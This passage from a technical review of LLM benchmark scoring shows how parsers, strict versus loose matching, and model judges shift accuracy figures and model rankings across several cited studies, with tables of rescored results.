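Lyu found similar variety in code for text-only benchmarks. Nine extractors copied from six public repositories did five different things with a response they could not read, from returning nothing to returning the entire response. The extractor that returned the entire response came from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project that trains reasoning models, and it looks for an answer in a LaTeX box. Lyu ran it on whole responses, which the project does not do, and compared the first character of the result with the answer key. A response that began with "Answer"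 then counted as option A. Accidental matches like this caused 7.0% of outputs from the original models and 4.6% of outputs from versions trained by reinforcement learning to be marked correct.

The prompt and the parser also have to match. The extractor in OpenAI's simple-evals looks for a line such as "Answer: B", which simple-evals asks for in its own prompt but Lyu's prompts did not. It gave the trained model a score of exactly 0% in 14 of the 25 comparisons where another extractor could read both models' answers.

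### Larger models and rankings

Hasan and Lwowski's audit of image benchmarks covered only models small enough to fit on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory, with weights stored at 4-bit precision to save space. A check at 8-bit precision did not restore compliance. They tested no proprietary or much larger models, which may trigger the fallback far less often. *MMMU* examined 150 errors by GPT-4V, a leading model at the time, and attributed only 1% to answer extraction.

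Outside MMAD and ScienceQA, the fallback usually added 1 to 5 points, and at most about 10. Changing it did not reliably reorder the models. Marking unreadable answers wrong put a different model first on MMMU, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58). Changing the parser had a larger effect. Accepting both answer forms on ScienceQA moved Llama from last place to fourth.

These results provide little evidence that fallbacks have distorted rankings of the strongest models. The first-or-last-letter problem is more likely to persist, because it affects even models that follow the required output format perfectly and arises whenever a model discusses the options before choosing one.

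### Strict-match and flexible-extract on GSM8K

Some public tools already report two scores for the same responses. For example, the GSM8K task in the lm-evaluation-harness has two filters. Strict-match takes the first number that directly follows four hash signs, while flexible-extract ignores the hash signs and takes the last number in the response. If either filter finds nothing, it normally returns the string "[invalid]", which matches no reference answer.

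Flexible-extract can read an answer when the marker is missing, as in "She earns 18 dollars", or when something comes between the marker and the number, as in "#### $21", which strict-match cannot read because of the dollar sign. Neither filter can read a number spelled out in words. Flexible-extract takes the last number without checking that it is the answer. Lyu found that it sometimes returns a run of punctuation with no digit in it, because its pattern accepts points and commas as well as digits.

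The same names can refer to different patterns. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that in the GSM8K-CoT variant of the task, strict-match looks for a number after "The answer is". The study kept the strict results as its main ones, partly because the last-number rule can replace a correct strict answer with a wrong one.

How often scoring code fails to read an answer depends on the model. *zip2zip++* (2026), which develops a way to shorten the text that models process, reports that the unmodified Phi-3.5-mini scored 37% under strict-match and 75% under flexible extraction, which takes the last number in the response. A larger model scored 66% under strict-match and 49% under flexible extraction. In 275 of its 1,319 responses, the larger model answered and then continued into a new problem, so the last number belonged to the wrong question.

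The choice of filter can reverse a conclusion. *vSkipper* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a version of it that skips some layers to run faster. Skipping layers lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.5 points under flexible-extract but raised it by 5.3 points under strict-match.

Strict-match could not extract an answer from 271 of the ordinary model's 1,319 responses, compared with 121 from the layer-skipping model. But on 38 questions, the layer-skipping model added a line such as "Confidence: 95%" after its answer, and flexible-extract took the number in that line as the answer. This never happened with the ordinary model.

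*vSkipper* resolves the conflict by using strict-match when it finds a number and flexible-extract otherwise. Under this rule, skipping layers lowers the score by 3.3 points. *zip2zip++* uses almost the same rule, which raised its larger model's score from 49% to 70% and changed no other result by more than half a point. The combined rule keeps any answer the strict filter can read, even if a stray number appears later in the response. It can still misread a response that has no marker.

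A more permissive rule can lower the score. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) scored one set of outputs with three rules. The strict rule credited 1,159 answers and the last-number rule 1,192. The third rule used looser patterns meant to recognise a final answer, but it credited only 720 because those patterns also matched intermediate steps in the arithmetic. Flexible-extract is therefore best understood as a second parser with different faults. It approximates the semantic tier only for models that stop writing soon after they answer.

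*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of multiple-choice questions, adds tolerance in a fixed order. Its strict filter accepts only a letter inside a pair of answer tags. The softer filter tries that pattern first, and if it fails, tries these in turn:

- the first letter from A to D inside the tags, even with other text around it
- a bare letter with no tags
- a letter followed by punctuation and text, such as "B. Paris"
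- an explicit phrase such as "the answer is B"

Any other response scores zero. Each step runs only if the earlier ones fail, so the softer filter cannot change an answer the strict one has already read. *INCLUDE-2.0* also reports the share of each model's responses that each step catches, which shows where the extra credit comes from.

"Strict" and "loose" have a different meaning in the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), which uses the same extraction patterns for both of its GSM8K scores. The strict score requires the extracted answer to match the reference exactly, while the loose score requires only a matching substring. Taken literally, a substring rule would accept 15 when the reference is 5. The report uses the loose score because Gemma 3 models did badly under the strict one.

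Scores also change when developers update the code. EleutherAI's *lm-eval v0.4.2 Release Notes* record that an update to the parsing for MGSM, a multilingual version of GSM8K, raised an English score from 0 to 50%. Another update raised the score of a model called Orca 2 from 0% to 42% on a set of reasoning tasks. The second update also changed the prompts, so some of the gain may come from changes in the model's answers, but in both cases the original zero was almost useless as a measure of the model's ability.

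### IFEval's strict and loose accuracy

IFEval measures how well models follow instructions that a program can check, such as "write at least 300 words" or "use no commas". *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) defines 25 types of instruction and provides 541 prompts, each with one or more of them. The prompts have no reference answers, so every failure is a failure to follow an instruction. Looser scoring here accepts small breaches of the instruction itself, whereas semantic scoring recovers a right answer from a bad format.

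Strict accuracy checks the response as the model wrote it. Loose accuracy checks eight versions and gives credit if any of them passes. Three kinds of edit, applied alone or in combination, produce the versions:

- removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic text
- removing the first line, which may be an introduction such as "Sure, here it is:"
- removing the last line, which may be a closing remark such as "Hope it helps."

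In one example, the model must end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". If it puts that sentence in bold, the response fails the strict check because of the asterisks but passes the loose check. If an introduction spans two lines, the loose check removes only the first, so the second may still cause a failure.

The original response is one of the eight versions, so any response that passes the strict check also passes the loose one, and loose accuracy can never be lower than strict accuracy, unlike flexible-extract's score on GSM8K. The share of prompts on which GPT-4 followed every instruction rose from 76.9% under the strict check to 79.3% under the loose one. For PaLM 2 S, a smaller model from Google, it rose from 43.1% to 47.0%. About 10% of GPT-4's strict failures and 7% of PaLM 2 S's therefore passed the loose check.

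Some of those reversals may be wrong. If a response exceeds a word limit by five words, deleting its first line can bring it under the limit. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem with word counts and offer loose accuracy as a complement to the strict score. The code also applies the loose test to each instruction separately. Suppose a prompt forbids commas and asks for highlighted sections marked with asterisks. A response can pass the comma test with its first line removed and the highlighting test with that line kept, even if no single version passes both.

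Developers still use both strict and loose scoring. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives results for both and scores any response in the wrong language as zero, however many explicit instructions it follows.

Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a version for the UK government's open-source evaluation software, reports a final accuracy that averages four scores: strict and loose accuracy by prompt, and strict and loose accuracy by instruction. GPT-4's original results would give 81.3% by that formula. This figure alone does not show how many failures were due to stray asterisks or an introductory line.

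## Rescoring the same responses under different rules

Rescoring saved responses isolates the scoring effect, because only the rule changes. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), a careful example of this method, trains a model on mathematics problems while limiting how much the model can reveal about any single training prompt. Its strict score is the share of 4,499 test problems with a correct answer in a LaTeX box. Its "format-robust" score uses the same responses and keeps every verdict on a boxed answer. When a response has no box, the extraction code looks for a final answer statement, then a concluding step, then the last line. The code never reads the reference answer, so it cannot select a number just because it matches. The researchers developed the rules on the original model's responses and corrected them before they knew which responses came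 from which version of the model.

The training seemed to help more under the strict rule than under the format-robust one. Improvements on the 668 problems where the original model had boxed no answer added 2.75 points to overall accuracy under the strict rule and 1.49 under the format-robust rule. Changes on the other 3,831 problems lowered it by 0.24 points under both. About half of the total strict gain therefore came from putting answers in boxes rather than from solving more problems.

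How much the matching rule changes a score also depends on the kind of answer. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) compares strict, medium and lenient matching. On one group of open-ended extraction questions, the average F1 score was 20.7 under strict matching, 42.7 under medium and 71.3 under lenient. Scores did not change on questions whose final answer had to be an exact count, aggregate or filtered set. Many of the open-ended answers were evidently close to the reference, although a rule that accepts answers with missing detail may also accept some wrong ones.

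### Twelve models on IndiaFinBench

Pall used this design to compare whole rankings. IndiaFinBench has 406 questions that an expert wrote from documents from India's securities regulator and central bank. Of these, 174 ask for a rule or threshold, 92 need arithmetic, 78 concern dates and the order of events, and 62 ask whether two passages contradict each other. Twelve models answered every question, with the relevant passage in the prompt.

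The strict scorer applies a sequence of tests and passes a response that meets any of them:

- the response matches the reference exactly, ignoring case and punctuation
- its words are similar enough to the reference on a fuzzy-matching scale (at least 0.72)
- it contains exactly the same set of numbers as the reference
- on contradiction questions, its first word is the right one of "Yes" and "No"

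This is looser than exact matching, and the similarity test could pass a wrong answer that shares most of the reference's words. The number test conflicts with the prompt, which told models to show their calculation steps on arithmetic questions, because any intermediate figure makes the two sets of numbers differ. A general instruction also told models to give only the answer, so the instructions contradicted each other.

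For the second score, Pall used phi4-mini, a small Microsoft model from a different family than any of the twelve tested models. It judged all 4,128 responses to the 344 questions that were not about contradictions, including responses that had passed strict scoring. It was instructed to accept different formatting, paraphrases, extra calculation steps and rounding within 1%. Contradiction questions were scored Yes/No under every rule.

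The third score is a composite that passes a response if either the strict scorer or the judge accepts it. Pall included it to show what happens when evaluators use a judge only to overturn failures, but does not treat it as authoritative.

| Rule | Accuracy | Failure rate | Highest accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 75.1–89.7% | 10.3–24.9% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1-Distill |
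| Judge-only | 87.2–94.8% | 5.2–12.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemma 3 4B |
| Strict-or-judge | 94.1–98.0% | 2.0–5.9% | DeepSeek-R1-Distill and LLaMA-3.3-70B | Gemma 3 4B |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 18.7 points under the judge and moved from tenth place to first. LLaMA-3.3-70B gained 4.9 points but fell from third to second-last, because most of the other models gained more. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 89.7% under both rules, and nine models overtook it. The published rates imply that the judge accepted 28 of its strict failures and rejected 28 of its strict passes, which left its total unchanged.

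The rank correlation between strict and judge-only accuracy was −0.273, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). The p-value was 0.39, meaning two unrelated rankings of twelve models would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 39% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that the rankings agree or that one reverses the other. A rough 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.4, so moderate agreement is still possible. Some of the difference between the rankings is probably noise, because the bottom seven models under strict scoring were mostly too close to tell apart.

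The judge also adds noise. Pall reran it with no rounding allowance and with a 0.1% allowance. The correlations with strict scoring were −0.32 and −0.13, respectively, so the main finding holds. But eleven of the twelve models scored lower with the 1% allowance than with none, and LLaMA-3.3-70B fell from 94.3% to 88.7%. A more generous allowance cannot lower a score if the judge applies it consistently, so the extra clause in the instructions must have changed other verdicts too.

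### From last place to joint first

DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model, came last under strict scoring, tied for seventh under the judge and tied for first under the composite. Pall's published rates and totals imply these counts for its 344 judged responses:

| Strict scorer | Judge | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | 222 |
| pass | fail | 23 |
| fail | pass | 93 |
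| fail | fail | 6 |

The model also failed 2 of the 62 contradiction questions, which brings its strict failures to 93 + 6 + 2 = 101 of 406 responses, or 24.9%. Under the judge alone, the total is 23 + 6 + 2 = 31, or 7.6%. Under the composite, it is 6 + 2 = 8, or 2.0%.

The composite makes the model look better because it uses the judge's verdict on the 93 responses the judge changed from fail to pass, but not on the 23 it changed from pass to fail. A rule requiring both scorers to accept a response would be just as easy to define and would give a failure rate of 30.5%.

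The judge overturned at least 80% of every model's strict failures. DeepSeek-R1-Distill had more strict failures to overturn, but its overturn rate of 93.9% was slightly below Kimi K2's 94.3%. When a judge overturns nearly all strict failures, the composite score is a poor indicator of how often the strict scorer failed a model.

The composite also doesn't show how often the judge rejected strict passes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill and LLaMA-3.3-70B tied for the highest composite score, but the judge rejected 9.4% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill's strict passes and 13.5% of LLaMA-3.3-70B's, the highest rate of any model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rejection rate, 2.8%, but seven models had higher composite scores. These rates don't show that the judge was right, and human readers often disagreed with it on disputed answers.

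Before running the judge, Pall committed to treating the model's rise from last place to the top as a central finding only if the judge supported it. This condition proved ambiguous because the rise appears under the composite but not under the judge alone. Pall reports both results.

### Length, output limits and a second run

Extra text around the answers does not explain why the judge overturned some strict failures. Pall tested this and found that the length of a response did not predict whether its strict failure would be overturned, after accounting for the task and the model.

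A sample of overturned responses contained several kinds of mismatch with the reference answers. Models wrote "50%" where the reference had "fifty per cent", put calculation steps or citations before the answer, or shortened the answer, as with "Six months" for "Six months after completion of the open offer". Pall describes these mismatches but does not claim that they explain why some models gained more than others.

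The models also had different output limits, ranging from 200 to 2,048 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no explicit limit. DeepSeek-R1-Distill had the highest limit, so running out of tokens doesn't explain its strict failures. The evaluation software separately limited each saved response to between 200 and 500 characters, and 13.4% of the judged responses were exactly at their limit. But on the 190 judged questions where no model's response reached the character limit, DeepSeek-R1-Distill was still last under strict scoring, at 70.0%, and in a five-way tie for first on the composite, at 98.4%.

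Pall then reran eleven of the models with a uniform limit of 512 tokens and saved the full responses. Strict accuracy changed by no more than 4.2 points for ten of them, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill rose from 75.1% to 85.7%. The same strict scorer had previously ranked it last, and the new score would place it second of the eleven.

This 10.6-point change came from differences in the responses, not from scoring. Some of the new responses were much terser. In one case the model answered "fifteen crore rupees" where it had earlier written a full sentence and then repeated the answer. The hosting service may have changed how it ran the model between the two dates, and saving the full text may also have helped. Pall does not settle on an explanation. The original responses show a very large scoring effect, but they are weak evidence that this model generally has trouble with the required format.

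### Truncated answers and selective rechecking

Rescoring can recover an answer only if the response contains one, so Yang and Hou (2026) recorded how each response ended before scoring it. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, they gave 150 competition mathematics questions from MATH and 150 school science questions from ARC-Challenge to three Qwen and two DeepSeek models. They prompted the models to reason first and end with a line beginning "FINAL:", so a response that ran out of tokens usually stopped before giving its answer.

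Yang and Hou sorted responses into five states. In the first three, a response hit the token limit without a final answer, hit the limit after giving one, or stopped normally without a readable answer. In the other two, it stopped normally with a readable answer, which the scoring code marked right or wrong. The table shows the first three states for MATH.

| Models and token limit | Responses | Hit limit, no answer | Hit limit after answering | Stopped, no readable answer |
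|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 2,048 | 450 | 49 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek, 2,048 | 300 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek, 8,192 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At the same limit, Qwen lost 10.9% of its MATH responses to truncation and DeepSeek lost 1.7%, a difference of 9.2 points (95% interval 5.2 to 13.7). No ARC response was in any of these states.

The scoring code put Qwen ahead of DeepSeek on MATH at the 2,048-token limit, with 82.9% accuracy against 75.0%. The code used fixed rules to decide whether two mathematical expressions were equal, and Yang and Hou suspected that it was rejecting right answers. They had three judge models recheck some of the failures. When a rechecked response counted as correct only if all three judges accepted it, DeepSeek went from 7.89 points behind Qwen to 6.89 points ahead (95% interval 3.11 to 11.22).

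At this limit, the judges rechecked 24 of Qwen's 450 responses and 70 of DeepSeek's 300, so Qwen could gain at most 5.3 points and DeepSeek up to 23.3. If the judges had overturned the same share of failures for both models, DeepSeek would have come out ahead at any share above 44%.

Most of this imbalance is defensible. Of Qwen's 77 failures on MATH, 49 were truncated responses with no answer to recheck, and the selection rule for DeepSeek also excluded such responses. But four other Qwen failures were unfairly left out, whereas all 70 comparable DeepSeek failures went to the judges. Crediting all four would add only 0.9 points to Qwen's accuracy, so the omission alone cannot explain the reversal.

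A larger uncertainty is that nobody rechecked the passes (373 for Qwen and 225 for DeepSeek). The procedure could therefore only raise scores, and the model family with more readable failures had more chances to gain. Yang and Hou attribute the reversal to selection and judging together, and do not present it as a corrected ranking.

The judges examined 164 suspected scoring errors across both token limits. The voting rule also affected the results, because Yang and Hou counted any response as wrong if the vote left it unresolved.

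| Voting rule | Correct | Wrong | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three judges agree | 118 | 21 | 25 |
| At least two agree | 134 | 29 | 1 |

Sixteen responses that failed under the unanimity rule passed under the majority rule. The gap between DeepSeek and Qwen was 6.89 points under both rules, because the switch changed both families' accuracy by the same amount. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the only judge, the gap was 6.00 points. All three judges were right on all 100 control answers with known verdicts, but the scoring code could already certify those answers, so they were probably easier than the disputed ones.

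### When format failures fall unevenly

Strict scoring can distort the differences between models when it penalises some more than others, as Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues (2025) show in *Script Fragmentation and Format*. They translated eight English benchmarks into Bengali and tested ten open models in both languages. Their response error rate is the share of responses that do not begin with a valid answer option, so it measures non-compliance for a scorer that reads only the start of a response. They scored the same responses by exact matching and with a model judge.

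The table shows how far accuracy in English exceeded accuracy in Bengali, in points, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Response error rate, English | Response error rate, Bengali | Gap, exact match | Gap, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama3.1:70b | 0.7% | 1.0% | 13.3 | 9.5 |
| qwen2.5:72b | 0.9% | 24.7% | 29.5 | 8.9 |
| deepseek-r1:70b | 49.4% | 20.0% | −17.9 | 5.7 |
| mistral:7b | 73.3% | 72.1% | 5.8 | 29.9 |

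Exact matching more than tripled the apparent gap for qwen2.5:72b, which broke the format mostly in Bengali. It reversed the gap for deepseek-r1:70b, a reasoning model that often wrote out its reasoning before the answer, especially in English. On English questions, that model scored 45.8% under exact matching and 93.5% under the judge, the highest judged score of the ten models.

Exact matching can hide a gap between languages even when the error rates are equal. The rates for mistral:7b were almost the same in English and Bengali, but they were so high that exact matching gave it only 17.0% in English and 11.2% in Bengali. With both scores so low, the gap was only 5.8 points, compared with about 30 points under the judge.

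The average scores across all ten models are close, at 18.0 points for exact matching and 16.9 for the judge. This is mostly because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

The judge made systematic errors too. In HellaSwag, models choose the best continuation of a short passage. On the English version, seven models scored between 58% and 91% under exact matching but only 35% to 42% under the judge, which format errors cannot explain. Bhowmik and colleagues suspect that the judge compared a bare option label with the full text of the continuation and marked them as different answers. The main results for individual models hold without HellaSwag. The exact-match gap for qwen2.5:72b is still more than double the judge's, and the gap for deepseek-r1:70b still changes sign.

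Format can affect the strongest models too. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on new problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, in which contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples. A typical problem asks for a list of answers, and the scorer compares the list with the reference by position, so one missing line can cause every later answer to be marked wrong.

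The researchers scored the responses before and after light parsing, which removed item numbers and formatting marks and split single-line lists into separate items. The scores run from 0 to 100 and combine exact matches with partial credit for overlapping characters.

| Model | Before parsing | After parsing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 49.6 | 56.4 |
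| Kimi K2.6 | 45.2 | 45.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 30.5 | 45.0 |

GLM-5.2 trailed Kimi K2.6 by 14.7 points before parsing and by 0.2 points after. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both matched the expected line format on 92.9% of tasks, but parsing raised one model's score by 14.1 points and left the other's unchanged. A compliance rate based only on line layout can miss other problems that prevent a match, such as a label in front of an answer.

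Parsing also moved Gemini 3.6 Flash ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. The organisers used the parsed scores to choose the two leading frontier models for human grading by the olympiad's jury. The jury gave Gemini 3.6 Flash a score equivalent to a silver medal. It did not grade GPT-5.6 Sol, which would have been the second model chosen on the unparsed scores.

The jury ranked the five systems it graded in the same order as their parsed scores, but with wider gaps. It scored the two frontier models about 4 points higher and the three weaker systems 12 to 14 points lower. These differences do not measure parsing errors, because the jury also graded explanations and the automatic scoring gave partial credit for overlapping characters. The contest had only 14 tasks, so small differences between models mean little.

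### Recovering an answer without judging it

MedVision tests how well models detect and measure things in medical images, and its published scores count an answer only if it appears inside a pair of answer tags. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* describes a second program that uses a language model to reread every response and find the answer wherever it appears. This role is more limited than that of most model judges, which usually decide whether an answer is right.

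This judge receives neither the image nor the correct measurement. It must quote the passage that contains the answer, and ordinary code then finds the quotation in the original response and extracts the numbers from it. The judge therefore cannot insert a number that the model never wrote, though it could still quote the wrong passage.

| Task | Responses | Readable inside tags | Readable after second pass |
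|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour and lesion measurement | 43,938 | 77.0% | 89.7% |
| Angle and distance measurement | 37,080 | 73.8% | 90.1% |
| Detection | 415,278 | 93.4% | 98.4% |

The share of Llama-3.2-11B's responses on tumours and lesions that contained a readable answer rose from 14.5% to 97.9%. MedVision calls this share the "success" rate and concludes that almost all of the model's "failure" was formatting. However, the rate does not account for whether the measurements are accurate.

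The second pass only adds answers that the first pass missed. This resembles IndiaFinBench's composite, but the bias is smaller because a recovered answer does not automatically count as correct. The usual scoring code still compares it with the correct measurement, so recovering a bad measurement can make a model look worse. The second pass never changes an answer that the first pass found, so any misreading by the first pass remains. As a check, the program reports how often the two passes agree on responses that both can read.

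MedVision publishes the two sets of results side by side. It also recommends keeping the judge's output, because rerunning the judge can produce different results even on identical hardware.

### Lost skill or lost format

Strict scores can be particularly misleading when researchers modify a model and test what it has lost. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, a fine-tuned model appeared to lose much of its ability to extract fields from documents, failing 72 of 160 items under strict scoring. Accepting equivalent forms overturned 69 of those failures. When the researchers repeated the training with eight random seeds, accepting equivalent forms raised average accuracy from 61.6% to 98.8%.

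*zip2zip++* compares an ordinary Phi-3.5-mini with two versions that process compressed text. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, both of these versions scored 1% under the strict rule. Under flexible extraction, the older method scored 15% and the newer one 24%, an improvement that the strict rule had hidden. Both versions also did worse than the ordinary model on IFEval, which suggests that their low strict scores mainly reflected a real decline in instruction following rather than in mathematical ability.

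A smaller difference in format compliance can make one method look more accurate than another. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* tested two ways of compressing the data that a model stores while it generates text. One method scored higher on GSM8K under strict-match, but it also had fewer unreadable responses (227 against 256). Under flexible-extract, which could read nearly every response, the two methods scored 5.1 and 5.3 points below the uncompressed model. These results give little reason to prefer either method for accuracy.

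Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, studied how further training on something unrelated affects a model trained to reason. On an arithmetic task, some strict scores fell while a more tolerant score held steady. The choice of scoring rule also affected the interpretation of a mathematics experiment, in which a model had seen the same worked solutions about eight times each. Its score fell from 95.4% to 22.5% after twenty training updates on puzzles that came with only final answers. Sheikh asked whether the model had lost the ability to reason or only the habit of doing so.

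One test prevented the model from ending its response before it had closed its reasoning section. The model then wrote one boxed answer after another until it ran out of tokens. Under Sheikh's preregistered scoring rule, this intervention recovered none of the lost accuracy, which suggested that the model had lost ability. Under a rule that scored the first boxed answer in the same responses, it recovered about half.

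Sheikh chose the looser rule after seeing the responses, so the rescoring alone is weak evidence that the model kept its mathematical ability. A separate experiment gave stronger evidence. Five updates of reasoning training, on problems the model had not seen, restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. That is too little training to reteach the mathematics, so the ability had probably survived.

### What saved responses cannot settle

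Two scoring rules can disagree about a response without either being right. On IndiaFinBench, the strict scorer and the judge gave different verdicts on 116 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill's 344 judged responses. Counting these disagreements measures the effect of changing the scoring rule, but deciding which verdicts are right requires outside evidence, such as human readings of the responses, and a decision about what the score is for.

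Saved responses also cannot show what a model would have answered under another prompt or token limit. Yang and Hou found five DeepSeek responses that were truncated at 2,048 tokens. When the models answered the same questions again with a limit of 8,192, three answers were right and two were wrong. Rescoring the truncated responses under any reasonable rule would have left all five as failures.

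Sixteen teams in the linguistics contest asked their models for answers in JSON. Ten of them also submitted versions without it, and their JSON versions scored 4.66 points lower on average. The models may have solved fewer problems when they had to write JSON, or the teams' code may have had more trouble reading the results. Rescoring the saved JSON responses with a better parser could correct only the second problem.

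## How reliable the graders behind the semantic tier are

Mistakes by the semantic grader may account for part of any gap between strict and semantic failure rates. Several teams have estimated how often graders make such mistakes by comparing their labels with those of human readers or another model.

### Four kinds of grader

The least tolerant method uses equivalence rules, which compare an extracted answer with the reference after removing differences that don't matter, such as capitalization or fraction notation. These rules cannot help if the parser extracts nothing or a whole sentence, and somebody has to decide what counts as equivalent.

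That decision can change a score substantially. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, including CTI-Bench, in which models must name the group behind an attack. "Fancy Bear" and "APT28" are two names for one group, so a fair rule should accept either. CTI-Bench's lenient scoring also credits groups merely related to the correct one, and it raised Qwen3.6's score from 32% to 62% on 50 questions.

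Tolerant extraction patterns look for the answer in several forms or places, so they can find it despite a missing marker or extra text. Their main fault is extracting the wrong text. Another CTI-Bench task asks for a code that describes a vulnerability's severity. The prompt requires the code on the last line, but the released scorer takes the last code anywhere in the response. The two rules disagreed on 30.4% of the responses in which at least one of them found a code.

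Pattern matching can also extract answers from text that contains none. On the benchmark SecEval, the scoring code limited replies to five tokens, below the minimum GPT-5.4's hosting service accepts, so all 2,189 requests failed. The model still scored 0.3% because some letters in the error messages matched the answer key.

Trained extractors and classifiers are models fine-tuned for one grading job. The extractor xFinder, for example, reads a multiple-choice question and a response, then returns the chosen option or "[No valid answer]". A classifier reads the question, response and reference answer and estimates the probability that the response is correct. Both can handle wording that no pattern was written to match, but they can also learn the mistakes in their training labels.

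Model judges are the most tolerant graders because they can accept almost any wording of a right answer. A judge is a general-purpose language model that is given the question, the reference answer, the response and written instructions. It costs more than the other graders, and its verdicts depend on the instructions as well as the model.

### Failing to find the answer and failing to match it

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (*BERT-as-a-Judge*, 2026) tested pattern-based scoring on 36 open models and 15 benchmarks. They asked each model to end its response with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. The scorer extracted the text after that phrase and compared it with the reference, using exact match for multiple choice, word overlap for answers taken from a passage, and the Math-Verify software for mathematics.

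They separated the accuracy lost to parsing failures, where the pattern found nothing, from the accuracy lost to matching errors, where the pattern found something but the comparison misjudged it. The table shows changes in points relative to their reference labels.

| Model and task | Total change | From parsing | From matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 |
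| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B, answers from a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 |
| Gemma-3 4B, multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

Gemma-3 27B followed the required output format almost perfectly on the passage tasks but still lost 28.7 points. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute many such losses to wordy answers that use the required phrase but fail the comparison. On multiple choice, pattern-based scoring moved Qwen-3 32B down about 18 places among the 36 models and Gemma-3 4B up about six.

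Evaluators often save money by sending only unparseable responses to a more capable grader. This fixes parsing failures but not matching errors. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small classifier, tested it both on unparseable responses only and on all responses, and measured how often each method agreed with the reference labels.

| Task | Patterns only | Classifier for unreadable responses | Classifier for all responses |
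|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 90.5% | 97.7% |
| Answers from a passage | 73.0% | 75.2% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 89.9% | 93.9% |

The reference labels came from another language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5. Eleven people checked a random sample, and their 3,212 annotations agreed with the model's labels 97.5% of the time. Suppose a grader agrees with the labels a share *A* of the time, and the labels agree with people a share *ρ* of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the grader agrees with people this often:

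*ρA* + (1 − *ρ*)(1 − *A*)

For the classifier on multiple choice, this gives 95.3% instead of 97.7%. The assumption of independence is doubtful, because the classifier trained on Nemotron's labels and may have learned its mistakes. But even if the classifier repeated all of them, its agreement with people would be 95.2%, so the assumption barely affects the estimate.

Comparisons between graders are more vulnerable to this problem. The classifier's training data included SQuAD-v2, where it agreed with Nemotron 89.3% of the time, compared with 81.1% for the general-purpose judge Gemma-3 12B. On DROP, which was not in the training data, Gemma agreed with Nemotron more often than the classifier did (92.5% versus 88.2%). Part of the classifier's lead on SQuAD-v2 may therefore come from learning how Nemotron grades.

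Human labels also contain errors. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues examined the 80 disagreements between people and Nemotron and attributed 33% to responses that a grader could reasonably judge either way. People had misread the response in 19% of cases and Nemotron in 17%.

A single agreement figure can also make a bad grader look good. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models were right about 32% of the time, so a grader that failed every response would agree with the labels about 68% of the time. Pattern-based scoring did about the same, at 68.0%. BLEURT, an older automatic metric, agreed with the labels 80.0% of the time on a hard mathematics competition but only 18.4% of the time on easy arithmetic problems, as expected if it failed nearly every response. Validation studies should therefore report over-credit and under-credit separately, which the correction for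 grader error also requires.

### Graders against human readers

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a multilingual model, compares grading by pattern matching, model judges and a human reader. The human reader checked 100 responses from each of three models on four benchmarks. The judge score is the average verdict of three language models. The table shows accuracy for the pairs of models where the choice of grader mattered most.

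| Benchmark | Model | Patterns | Judges | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Gemma-3-27B | 80% | 80.0% | 80% |
| MMLU | Qwen-3-32B | 79% | 84.0% | 85% |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma-3-27B | 59% | 61.0% | 59% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen-3-32B | 59% | 73.7% | 73% |
| GSM8K | Gemma-3-27B | 82% | 93.0% | 93% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.3-70B | 57% | 92.3% | 92% |

On MMLU, Gemma scored higher than Qwen under pattern matching, but the judges and the human reader scored Qwen higher. Gemma's lead under pattern matching was a single response, so this reversal is weak evidence by itself. The effects were larger on the other two benchmarks. Pattern matching produced a tie on MMLU-Pro, where the human reader found a 14-point gap, and a 25-point gap on GSM8K, where the reader found a 1-point gap.

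The accuracy measured by the judges was within 2 points of the human figure for all twelve combinations of model and benchmark. But pattern matching did better on Gemma's MMLU-Pro responses, agreeing with the human reader on every one, while the judges scored Gemma 2 points too high. *EuroLLM-22B* attributes much of the MMLU reversal to Gemma following the requested format more closely.

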